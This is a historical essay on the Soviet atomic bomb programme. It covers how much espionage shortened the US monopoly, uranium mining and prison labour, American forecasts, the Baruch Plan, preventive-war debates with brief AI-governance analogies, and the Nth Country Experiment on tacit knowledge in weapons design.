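Rhodes bases his estimate of two years mainly on the plutonium news, which reached the Soviets in March 1943, 29 months before the Smyth Report would have told them in August 1945. That gap probably overstates the time saved. American, German and British scientists had all worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb by early 1941, and Soviet physicists might have done so before the war ended. Kurchatov also had too few staff and too little uranium to make full use of the extra months. But he did start designing a reactor in 1943, so the news saved some time.

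Holloway's estimate rests more on the quality of Soviet physics. In an unpublished 1941 paper, Zeldovich and Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the figure in the MAUD report. They used no stolen documents and started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published. Physicists this good could have built a bomb on their own, but we can't tell from their ability whether they would have finished in 1950 or 1952.

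The date of the first Soviet enriched uranium is a partial check on how much time espionage saved. If Soviet scientists had failed with plutonium, they could have used the simpler uranium bomb from about 1951, two years after the actual test. They might have done so sooner if they had put more effort into enrichment. A saving of one to two years therefore seems more likely than none or three, which means the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies.

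Britain's experience also suggests that inside knowledge could save only a limited amount of time. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs worked at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, after the war, but Britain still took six years to build its own bomb. It had more direct access to American experience than the Soviet Union did, but it put far less money and labour into the work.

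## Uranium, factories and the scale of the Soviet effort

By the end of 1945 Britain and the Soviet Union both knew a lot about the American bomb, but neither had any fissile material. To make it, they had to find uranium, purify it and build factories of a kind that existed only in North America. Ord divides the work on a bomb into "insight", where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", which takes money and large numbers of less skilled workers. The Soviets got much of the insight from spies and the Smyth Report, but they had to do the grind themselves.

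### What the Manhattan Project cost

The American programme spent $1.83 billion between the discovery of fission and August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand. Working conditions were so bad that people kept leaving, and about 500,000 worked on it in total. Construction took about two-thirds of both the money and the labour.

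Ord puts the peak cost, in 1944, at about 0.4% of that year's US GDP. He puts the whole cost at 0.75% of a single year's GDP, which averages about 0.25% a year over the three years from September 1942. (He also writes at one point that the peak was a two-thousandth of GDP, or 0.05%, which does not fit his other numbers.) The United States could easily afford this during the war, since the total equaled only nine days of its military spending.

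The three plants that separated uranium at Oak Ridge took 51% of the money. Gaseous diffusion took 26%. It pushes uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation, which bends a beam of uranium atoms with a magnet, took 24%, and a third method took 1%. The uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

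Some of this expense came from the choice of method. American and Soviet engineers both tried and abandoned centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. After the war, small teams in both countries made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and Ord reports that they were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Uranium could therefore have been enriched more cheaply in the 1940s, but the Americans had not found out how, so nobody could copy the cheaper method from them.

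### The attempt to own the ore

Groves also tried to keep uranium ore away from other countries. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he began with a secret survey of the world's deposits, for which his staff gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium, a metal that can be turned into another fissile material. The Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by passing tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 the Trust persuaded Belgium to sell it the whole output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo.

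Gordin writes that the Trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, while Ord gives about 90% of the high-grade ore. The higher figure goes back to a secret letter that Groves wrote in 1945 to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. Groves counted only the output of countries that already produced uranium, which left out any ore that nobody had started to mine. He estimated that the Trust's members held 60% of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, but only 35% of the poorer ones that might be mined in ten years or more if cost did not matter. Russia and Argentina had the other 65% of those poorer deposits.

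Groves told Patterson that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He was not very worried about Russian ore, because he thought the Russians probably could not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The following month, Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

The Trust made it harder for the Soviet Union to buy ore abroad, but the Soviet shortage also had older causes, and we can't separate their effects. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) explains that the Bolsheviks largely banned private enterprise, so scientists had to look for deposits themselves. The government would pay for mining only if uranium had a practical use, and the scientists could not find a use without more uranium to study. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons. The secret police took over the mines in 1944 and made camp prisoners work in them, but in the spring of 1945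 they still had only 430 tons of ore, which contained much less uranium.

Other countries had not looked very hard for uranium either, because before the war it had few uses besides making a yellow pigment. Gordin notes that people thought it was rare until governments began searching for it and found plenty. The Trust could buy up the mines that existed in 1945, but it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from opening new ones in its own territory and in the countries its army occupied.

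### German uranium and the first reactor

In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton went to Germany to look for uranium. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to come under Soviet occupation. Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin found another 100 tons hidden in the town of Neustadt. Shamberg (2001), a former Soviet economist, adds in the history *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that the Germans had taken some of their uranium from occupied Belgium. Some of it had therefore probably come from the Congo, like the uranium in the American bombs.

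Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that, according to Khariton, Kurchatov thought this find had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. It may have sped up the bomb by less than a year, because the reactor that made the bomb's plutonium was a separate project with its own uranium supply. The find was still large by the standards of Groves, who assumed in his letter to Patterson that an atomic project needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Soviets had found nearly that much seven months before the letter.

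A reactor needs very pure uranium metal, because many impurities absorb neutrons. Soviet metallurgists made their first ingot in December 1944. It weighed just over a kilogram, and Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes. The German uranium reached the Soviet Union at the end of 1945, and staff at a factory near Moscow learned to turn it into metal between June and November 1946. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German project, helped to develop the process and later became a Hero of Socialist Labor. Russian writers have proudly compared these six months with the 23 months that the Americans needed. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Americans did not have Riehl's help and could not know in advance that the process would work.

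Kurchatov started the F-1 reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It contained 45 tonnes of uranium and about 400 tonnes of graphite. A Moscow factory had replaced all its equipment to make the graphite. F-1 could make only small amounts of plutonium, but engineers used it to work out the size and operating conditions of the much larger reactor they were planning in the Urals.

### Mines and prison camps

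Most of the uranium for later reactors came from outside the Soviet Union. Soviet geologists began searching Saxony, in eastern Germany, in September 1945. Wismut, the mining company that grew out of this search, reports producing 17.2 tonnes of uranium in 1946. Shamberg gives figures for the main mining enterprise in Soviet Central Asia and for four countries under Soviet influence: East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland.

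| Year | Central Asia (tonnes of uranium) | Eastern Europe (tonnes of uranium) | Eastern Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60 | – |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

The Central Asian ore was very poor. In 1947 the mills there processed 176,600 tonnes of it to get 66 tonnes of uranium, or about 2,700 tonnes of ore per tonne of uranium. In 1944 and 1945, donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore along paths in the Pamir mountains. Only 565 people worked in the Soviet uranium mines in April 1945, but the Central Asian enterprise alone employed more than 18,000 by the beginning of 1950. The Soviet Union did not find a rich and secure deposit of its own until 1963.

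Holloway breaks down the official figure of more than 600,000 workers in 1951 as follows:

- about 200,000 miners in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany
- more than 100,000 people mining and prospecting in the Soviet Union
- more than 200,000 construction workers
- about 100,000 people in the weapons laboratory and the plants for plutonium and enriched uranium

The Soviet total is almost five times the American peak of 125,000, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The American figure excludes the miners in the Congo, and the Soviet one is from two years after the first Soviet test, when the country was building more reactors. Without the miners and prospectors, the Soviet figure is about 300,000.

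No source gives a reliable total for the prisoners. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a Physics Today review of a Russian history by Kruglov, says that there were hundreds of thousands of workers in the late 1940s and that many of the builders were prisoners. According to Shamberg, about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium plant in 1947 and 1948, and 7,000 prisoners worked on the main enrichment plant. A prisoner at the enrichment plant who exceeded his daily quota by enough could have that day counted as three days of his sentence.

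### The plutonium plant

Engineers began designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before F-1 ran, and construction started in the Urals the same year. The reactor reached its planned power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. It broke down repeatedly, and in January 1949 the engineers shut it down for major repairs that lasted until the end of March. Holloway recalls a shutdown of a year, but by Shamberg's dates it lasted only two to three months. Shamberg's dates are probably more reliable because he took them from detailed Russian histories.

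The historian Kate Brown found that accidents at the plant began on its first day of operation. Its managers, rushing to produce bomb cores, saved money on training, safety and radiation monitoring. To keep the work secret, security officials did not tell workers how harmful the radioactive materials were.

The uranium that came out of the reactor contained very little plutonium. Chemists recovered only about 0.01% of its weight, or 100 grams per tonne. A core like the one in the Nagasaki bomb, with about 6 kilograms of plutonium, would therefore need:

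6,000 g ÷ 100 g per tonne = 60 tonnes of uranium

Each tonne also took 11.6 tonnes of nitric acid, 11 tonnes of sodium acetate and 2,000 tonnes of cooling water. The chemical plant delivered its first product in February 1949. On 14 April the metalworkers made a piece of plutonium weighing 8.7 grams, and at the beginning of August they finished the two hemispheres for the bomb. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August.

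Enriching uranium was harder still. The Smyth Report led the Soviets to choose gaseous diffusion, but they had to develop the barriers themselves, with about a million pores in every square centimetre. The first machines started in 1948 and broke down, and so much of the gas decomposed that hardly any enriched uranium reached the end of the plant. Kikoin consulted German specialists, who were astonished by the plant's scale and could not help. Beria gave the staff three months to fix the plant and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread to take to prison. After many changes, it still enriched uranium to only 75%, while a bomb needed 94%. A second plant, with a 6,000-tonne electromagnet, had to finish the enrichment for a bomb that the Soviets tested in 1951. By Shamberg's dates, Britain mastered gaseous diffusion only in 1956 and France in 1967.

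### Physics, plant or ore

The four years from Stalin's decree of 20 August 1945 to the first test fall into three stages:

- decree to first experimental reactor: 16 months
- experimental reactor to production reactor: 18 months
- production reactor to bomb test: 14 months

The final date depended on plutonium production rather than physics. According to Shamberg, the designers had solved every design problem by January 1949, seven months before the plutonium parts were ready. But the designers had also missed the 1947 target, and in February 1948 the government acknowledged unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. If the plutonium had arrived in 1947, the design would probably not have been ready.

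The shortage of uranium mattered most in the first stage. The director of the Central Asian mines recalled Stalin telling him that Kurchatov thought a bomb was realistic within about five years "if he could have uranium". Mellor also believes the shortage delayed the project in the first few years after the war. But the German uranium was in the Soviet Union for about a year before the F-1 reactor ran, and for much of that time the factory was still learning how to turn it into metal. By the end of 1947, the mines in Shamberg's table had supplied at least 335 tonnes of uranium. Shamberg blames the delays of 1948 and 1949 on breakdowns rather than a lack of fuel.

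The Soviet Union needed 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb, and spent most of that time building the production reactor and the chemical works and getting them to run properly. The United States took almost exactly as long, testing its first bomb 31 and a half months after its first reactor started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Soviets had a proven design to copy, while the Americans had richer ore and a much stronger economy, and these advantages seem to have roughly cancelled out.

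The Soviet Union was therefore already four years behind when F-1 started, and the gap stayed the same after that. The Americans had a working reactor less than three months after starting their full-scale programme in September 1942, mainly because they already had the uranium and had done much of the research. The Soviets needed 16 months. If Kurchatov had received enough pure uranium and graphite for F-1 on the day Stalin signed the decree, and the later stages had taken just as long, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb in the spring of 1948. The lack of materials delayed the bomb by at most 16 months, half the time the Soviets then needed to build the plants and make it.

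## How long Washington expected its monopoly to last, and what it did with it

The first Soviet test came sooner than almost anyone in Washington had expected. American officials had worked hard to predict it, because decisions about diplomacy and the size of the armed forces depended on how long the monopoly would last. Gordin has collected many of their forecasts, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), an article in the CIA's journal, covers the intelligence analysts' forecasts.

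| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | 1960–65 |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
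| October 1946 | US intelligence analysts | 4 to 7 years | 1950–53 |
| 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | at least 4 years | 1952 or later |
| September 1948 | CIA | probably a little under 5 years | mid-1953 (mid-1950 at the earliest) |
| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | about 4 years | 1952 |

Groves gave three ranges in three months. Between the two in the table, he told the House of Representatives that another powerful country would take 5 to 20 years to build a bomb, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy. Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer gave no number, but in April 1948 he wrote that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he admitted at a hearing in 1954 was "a bad guess".

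Only Vandenberg's first forecast was too short, and it was about when Russia could "work out this atom science", which is easier than building a bomb. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on a history of atomic intelligence, Nancy Gallagher notes that several scientists and diplomats did better, saying in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. She argues that officials who wanted to keep the monopoly, including Groves, created a false consensus by shutting such people out of the debate.

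### Why the forecasts were too long

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to make longer and less accurate forecasts. Groves knew how large the American factories were and about the secret attempt to buy up the world's uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met their leading Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos. The pattern is loose, though, since Bethe had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos and still forecast five years.

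Groves was right that mining and construction would delay the Soviets more than physics would. He did not allow for Stalin's ability to take resources from a poor population and factories from occupied countries without much unrest. None of the forecasters explicitly allowed for Soviet spying either, although Groves knew more about the leaks than anyone else.

Five years was a popular estimate throughout the period. People who said it in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, so the expected date kept moving. Forecasters also rarely explained what they meant by having a bomb. Gordin argues that this vagueness let people with contradictory reasons agree on a number, and that the agreement then made everyone more confident. He also sees the five-year habit in the CIA's forecast of September 1948, which gave the dates mid-1950, five years after the first bombs, and mid-1953, about five years from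 the date of writing. That may be a coincidence, because the analysts had already given a range of 1950 to 1953 in October 1946, when 1953 was still seven years away.

The analysts worked in the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA in 1947. Steury shows that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953. The following July the CIA's director sent Truman the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. ORE repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

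### The calcium from Bitterfeld

ORE had very little direct evidence. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists had stopped publishing anything useful about atomic energy. The analysts therefore relied on prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviets had, and on the American project to estimate how fast they could use it.

Better evidence of a Soviet nuclear programme arrived in December 1946 from a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. His factory was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. By mid-January the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to produce uranium metal, and nothing outside a nuclear programme would have needed so much. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars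 of it going to Riehl's uranium factory near Moscow.

That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a report of 1 June 1947, ORE accepted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but argued that the Soviets did not have enough ore to supply them. The calcium did suggest more uranium than the Soviets were mining. By Shamberg's numbers, the mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe produced about 275 tonnes of uranium in all of 1947, less than five months' supply at 60 tons a month. However, ORE underestimated how much uranium the Soviets had. It credited them with about 2,700 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, including reserves still in the ground, but the same mines had produced almost 4,000 tonnes by the end of 1950.

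The June report also contained a forecast for the worst case. ORE supposed that the Soviets had just started a small reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would now work as fast as the Americans. Adding the 31 and a half months that the United States had needed to get from there to a bomb test gives:

1 June 1947 + 31.5 months = mid-January 1950

ORE called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit". Kurchatov's F-1 reactor had in fact been running since 25 December 1946, and the same calculation from that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The close match is partly luck, since the two projects had different advantages that happened to cancel out. Still, the analysts had a nearly correct method, but used it only to set a limit they did not expect the Soviets to reach.

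The Americans had difficulty forecasting how long their monopoly would last because they knew only one of the three terms in the formula for a lead, their own build time. The Soviets kept the other two secret.

The leader may not notice when its lead ends. Soviet statements were no help. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, declared in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", almost two years before the first Soviet test, and the Soviet government kept quiet after the test itself. The American network for detecting atomic explosions was operating routinely only by the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive. On 9 September, as Burr (2019) describes, the CIA's director gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, at first refused to believe that the Soviets had tested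 a bomb. If the Soviets had met their original target of 1947, the Americans might have gone on believing in their monopoly after it was over.

### A monopoly with few bombs

For most of the four years, the United States had very few atomic bombs. The numbers come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column is the total explosive power divided by the number of bombs. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb released about 20.

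| Year | Bombs | Total power (kilotons) | Average per bomb (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 32 |

In September 1945, air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to be ready for a war with another great power. Groves told them the number was excessive. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. It did not reach 123 until 1949.

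Only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, complained about this secrecy in a 1949 speech, which the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces in part: "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" Most members of Congress had to debate the monopoly without knowing whether the stockpile was large enough to matter.

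The United States also had few aircraft that could deliver the bombs. At first, only the B-29, a propeller bomber, could carry them. It took one bomb at a time, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). Mechanics had to rebuild each aircraft's bomb bay to make room. They converted only 65, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wendover's Atomic Secret*. At the end of 1946, the Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attack, had 148 B-29s of all kinds, and three of its nine heavy bomber groups had no aircraft.

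The crews were not ready either. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he found that they had been practising at low altitude against targets marked with reflectors. He ordered every aircraft that could fly to make a realistic mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. *SAC's Half Century*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as recalling that "not one airplane, not one crew, completed the mission as briefed".

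### The Baruch Plan

While the stockpile was still tiny, the United States offered to give it up on certain conditions. The proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 said the American monopoly consisted of bombs, factories, raw materials, skilled people and know-how "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". The committee expected other countries to acquire all of these eventually.

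The committee wanted an international body to take over every dangerous activity, including uranium enrichment. Countries could run their own power plants but not the facilities that make fissile material. This would make cheating easier to detect, because any enrichment plant outside the international body would break the rules, and inspectors would not have to judge a government's intentions or search everywhere. Lilienthal knew that the Soviets would probably refuse, and compared the attempt to asking someone who had only ever jumped ten feet to leap a twenty-foot chasm.

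Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for violations. Inspectors would have immediate and unrestricted access to survey uranium throughout the Soviet Union. The United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working and there were guarantees against other weapons and against war itself.

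The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory and stop their own project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviets accepted some inspections and agreed that no country could veto the control agency's routine work. Baruch offered little in return and pressed for a vote in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland did not support the plan, and it never came into force.

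Gallagher regards Baruch's version as mainly a public relations exercise. She also connects it to the forecasts, because Baruch shared Groves's belief that the United States would find an "antidote" to atomic weapons before the Soviets could test one, which gave him less reason to trade the monopoly away. But better forecasts might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a full-scale programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and F-1 started up in the same month as the vote. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted the original proposal.

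*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, shows that researchers on AI governance have returned to this episode. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not accept such an arrangement for AI either. Zaidi and Dafoe find the episode more encouraging, because between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up a monopoly.

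### Preventive war and the dispute over a decisive advantage

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the plutonium bomb, favoured a preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build an arsenal. He thought war was coming anyway and would be much worse once both sides had bombs. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" is his best-known remark on the subject.

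Truman's government did not adopt the idea. Its war plan for 1949, code-named Trojan, provided for an atomic attack only if Soviet aggression forced the United States into a war. Forecasts that the monopoly would last until 1953 may have made the question seem less urgent in 1949.

Paul Christiano has argued that a four-year lead was probably long enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that whoever holds it can impose their will on every rival. He thinks the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to push its advantage. He guesses that a two-year lead would have been too short. He offers all this tentatively and has asked people who know the history better to correct him.

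Christiano's critics reply that the United States could not have crippled a large industrial country with fewer than a hundred bombs of about 20 kilotons and slow bombers that the new jet fighters could shoot down. They add that the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response, and that much of the Soviet atomic programme was in places the Americans did not know about. One of his defenders answers that the stockpile was small because the United States had stopped producing bombs at a wartime pace, and that a few successful raids on Moscow and the main arms factories might have made the Soviets surrender.

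American officers studied a version of this question in secret. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined the opening attack in the Trojan plan, which was to hit 70 urban areas in about 30 days. They estimated that it would:

- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%
- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million
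- cause severe fuel shortages, which would gradually weaken the Soviet armed forces

The Harmon Report concluded that atomic bombing would not make the Soviet Union surrender. It predicted that the bombing would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. It also predicted that the bombing would not seriously hinder a rapid Soviet advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany, ten times the report's highest estimate of deaths from the bombing, and had kept fighting.

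These estimates were optimistic about the bombers. Harmon and his colleagues had orders to leave aside the bombers' chances of getting through, so they assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. LeMay's crews could not have done that at the start of 1949. But the officers were judging the first month of a war that the Soviets had started. They still called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and they did not consider what the United States might have achieved by threatening to use it in peacetime.

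Such a threat would have been hard to enforce, because the Americans would have had to know whether Stalin had stopped the Soviet programme. In 1947 their analysts did not know that his first reactor had been running for five months. Christiano may be right about a government that had kept its factories at full production after 1945 and was willing to kill millions of people. But the United States had 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, which did not give it a decisive advantage.

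The United States' numerical advantage grew much larger after the monopoly ended. Its stockpile rose from 170 bombs in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953, but by then a war risked Soviet atomic attacks on American allies. One of Christiano's critics thinks the bomb is a poor guide to AI because the United States took years to get from the first bomb to mass production, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model almost at once. Running many copies still takes a lot of computing hardware, however.

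## The Nth Country Experiment and the time later states needed

Most of the later nuclear powers took far longer than three years to build a bomb, though many people had expected each to be faster than the last because it could learn from all the earlier ones. In March 1963, after Britain and France had followed the Soviet Union, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are only nine today, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). In 2009, two veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission, quoted by Hymans, still wrote that a well-industrialised society with enough talent, money and determination could get a bomb in less than three years.

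The belief was right about one part of the work, designing a bomb, which became much easier after 1945. An American weapons laboratory found this out by having beginners design one.

### Three physicists and a library

When France tested its first bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country came next. In the spring of 1964, a few months before China's first test, the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb for such a country. Both had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified records, has posted what the government has released about it.

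The laboratory set these rules:

- The physicists could read anything in the open literature but had to stay away from all classified information.
- The explosion had to be "militarily significant", so that a few such bombs would give a small nation real weight in its foreign relations.
- They could use computers and other unclassified technical support.
- If they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing. An intermediary took the description to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back.
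- They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer by raising an eyebrow.

The physicists still needed security clearances, because under American law a weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a secret document.

Livermore expected the experiment to last a year and appointed the two men for that long, but it had to reappoint them. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966, after three man-years of work. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test". They could have finished sooner, but they chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb that the United States dropped in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain,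 who reviewed the design, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

Before Dobson and Selden learned whether their bomb would have worked, the laboratory sent them to brief the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and other agencies. They gave the briefings in the style of a television news programme. Dobson said that after their last briefing at Livermore, a veteran weapons designer named James Frank told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

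The physicists thought the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had the advantage in numbers, experience and motivation. Their own advantages were knowing from the start that a bomb could work and being able to read twenty years of published research. According to Nautilus, much of what they read came from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology.

### Doubts about the result

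The government still keeps nearly all the technical content of the experiment secret. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) reports that the Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995 but withheld the bibliography and the conclusions about whether the design was practical. In January 2025 the National Security Archive reposted the summary report with a State Department announcement and a heavily censored account of the briefings, which includes some of the audience's questions. Someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore chose its young researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

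Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment succeeded. In the public parts of the summary report, only the young physicists express confidence in the design. Eby and Germain wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the team's numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The best evidence for success was therefore Dobson's memory, decades later, of what Frank had told him, and "the same order of magnitude" is a vague phrase. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have released a few kilotons at most.

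The documents posted in 2025 answer part of his objection, since people at Livermore evidently did regard the experiment as a success at the time. Frank told audiences at the briefings that the team had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, and that neither fact was secret. Robert Fulton, a State Department official who had attended a briefing, wrote to his colleagues that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". But Fulton was probably repeating what he had heard at the briefing, and neither man gave a figure for the design's explosive yield.

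The team also never had to build anything, and it assumed that the Nth country would already have the necessary factories and workshops. C. R. Henry, who estimated the costs, thought that the main expense would be the plutonium plants, at about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. His building estimate was about a sixth of what the Manhattan Project had spent on Hanford, even before allowing for inflation. The plants would have needed several hundred workers, so each year they would have used at least a hundred times as much labour as the entire design.

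### Skills that documents do not carry

Frank used the briefings to criticise the old idea that the atomic bomb had a secret which could be passed to another country on a few sheets of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but he thought understanding was much harder to transfer. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists of technology at the University of Edinburgh, developed this idea into a theory in a 1995 article, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people can ride a bicycle, but hardly anyone could explain how.

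Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, that even an experienced scientist may need personal teaching or long trial and error to carry out an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories, including bomb designers, who insisted that even the best computer programs could not replace judgement. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. At the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

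Physicists underestimated how much of this practical work a bomb would need. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them engineers working on problems that the physicists had not taken seriously. Livermore, founded in 1952, had access to all of Los Alamos's written records, but its first two bomb tests failed, and one left the bomb's tower standing. These failures are imperfect evidence for the theory, because Livermore was deliberately trying designs and materials that Los Alamos had not used.

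The British experience is better evidence, because the British set out to copy a bomb that worked. They had to leave their papers at Los Alamos, so after the war they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the original work. They could list the components but did not always know how to make them, because no one on the team had taken part in everything. In November 1944 British planners had expected a post-war research centre to need fewer than 400 people, including those working on weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The bomb they tested that year differed from the American one in several ways. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that Britain was also slow because it had less money for fissile material and because other government bodies would not release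 skilled people.

Soviet planners also underestimated how many people the work would take. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff his weapons laboratory, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. China got less help from the Soviet Union than it had expected. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply a sample bomb but never did, and Chinese colleagues remembered its two weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, the two designers left behind shredded papers that the Chinese managed to read.

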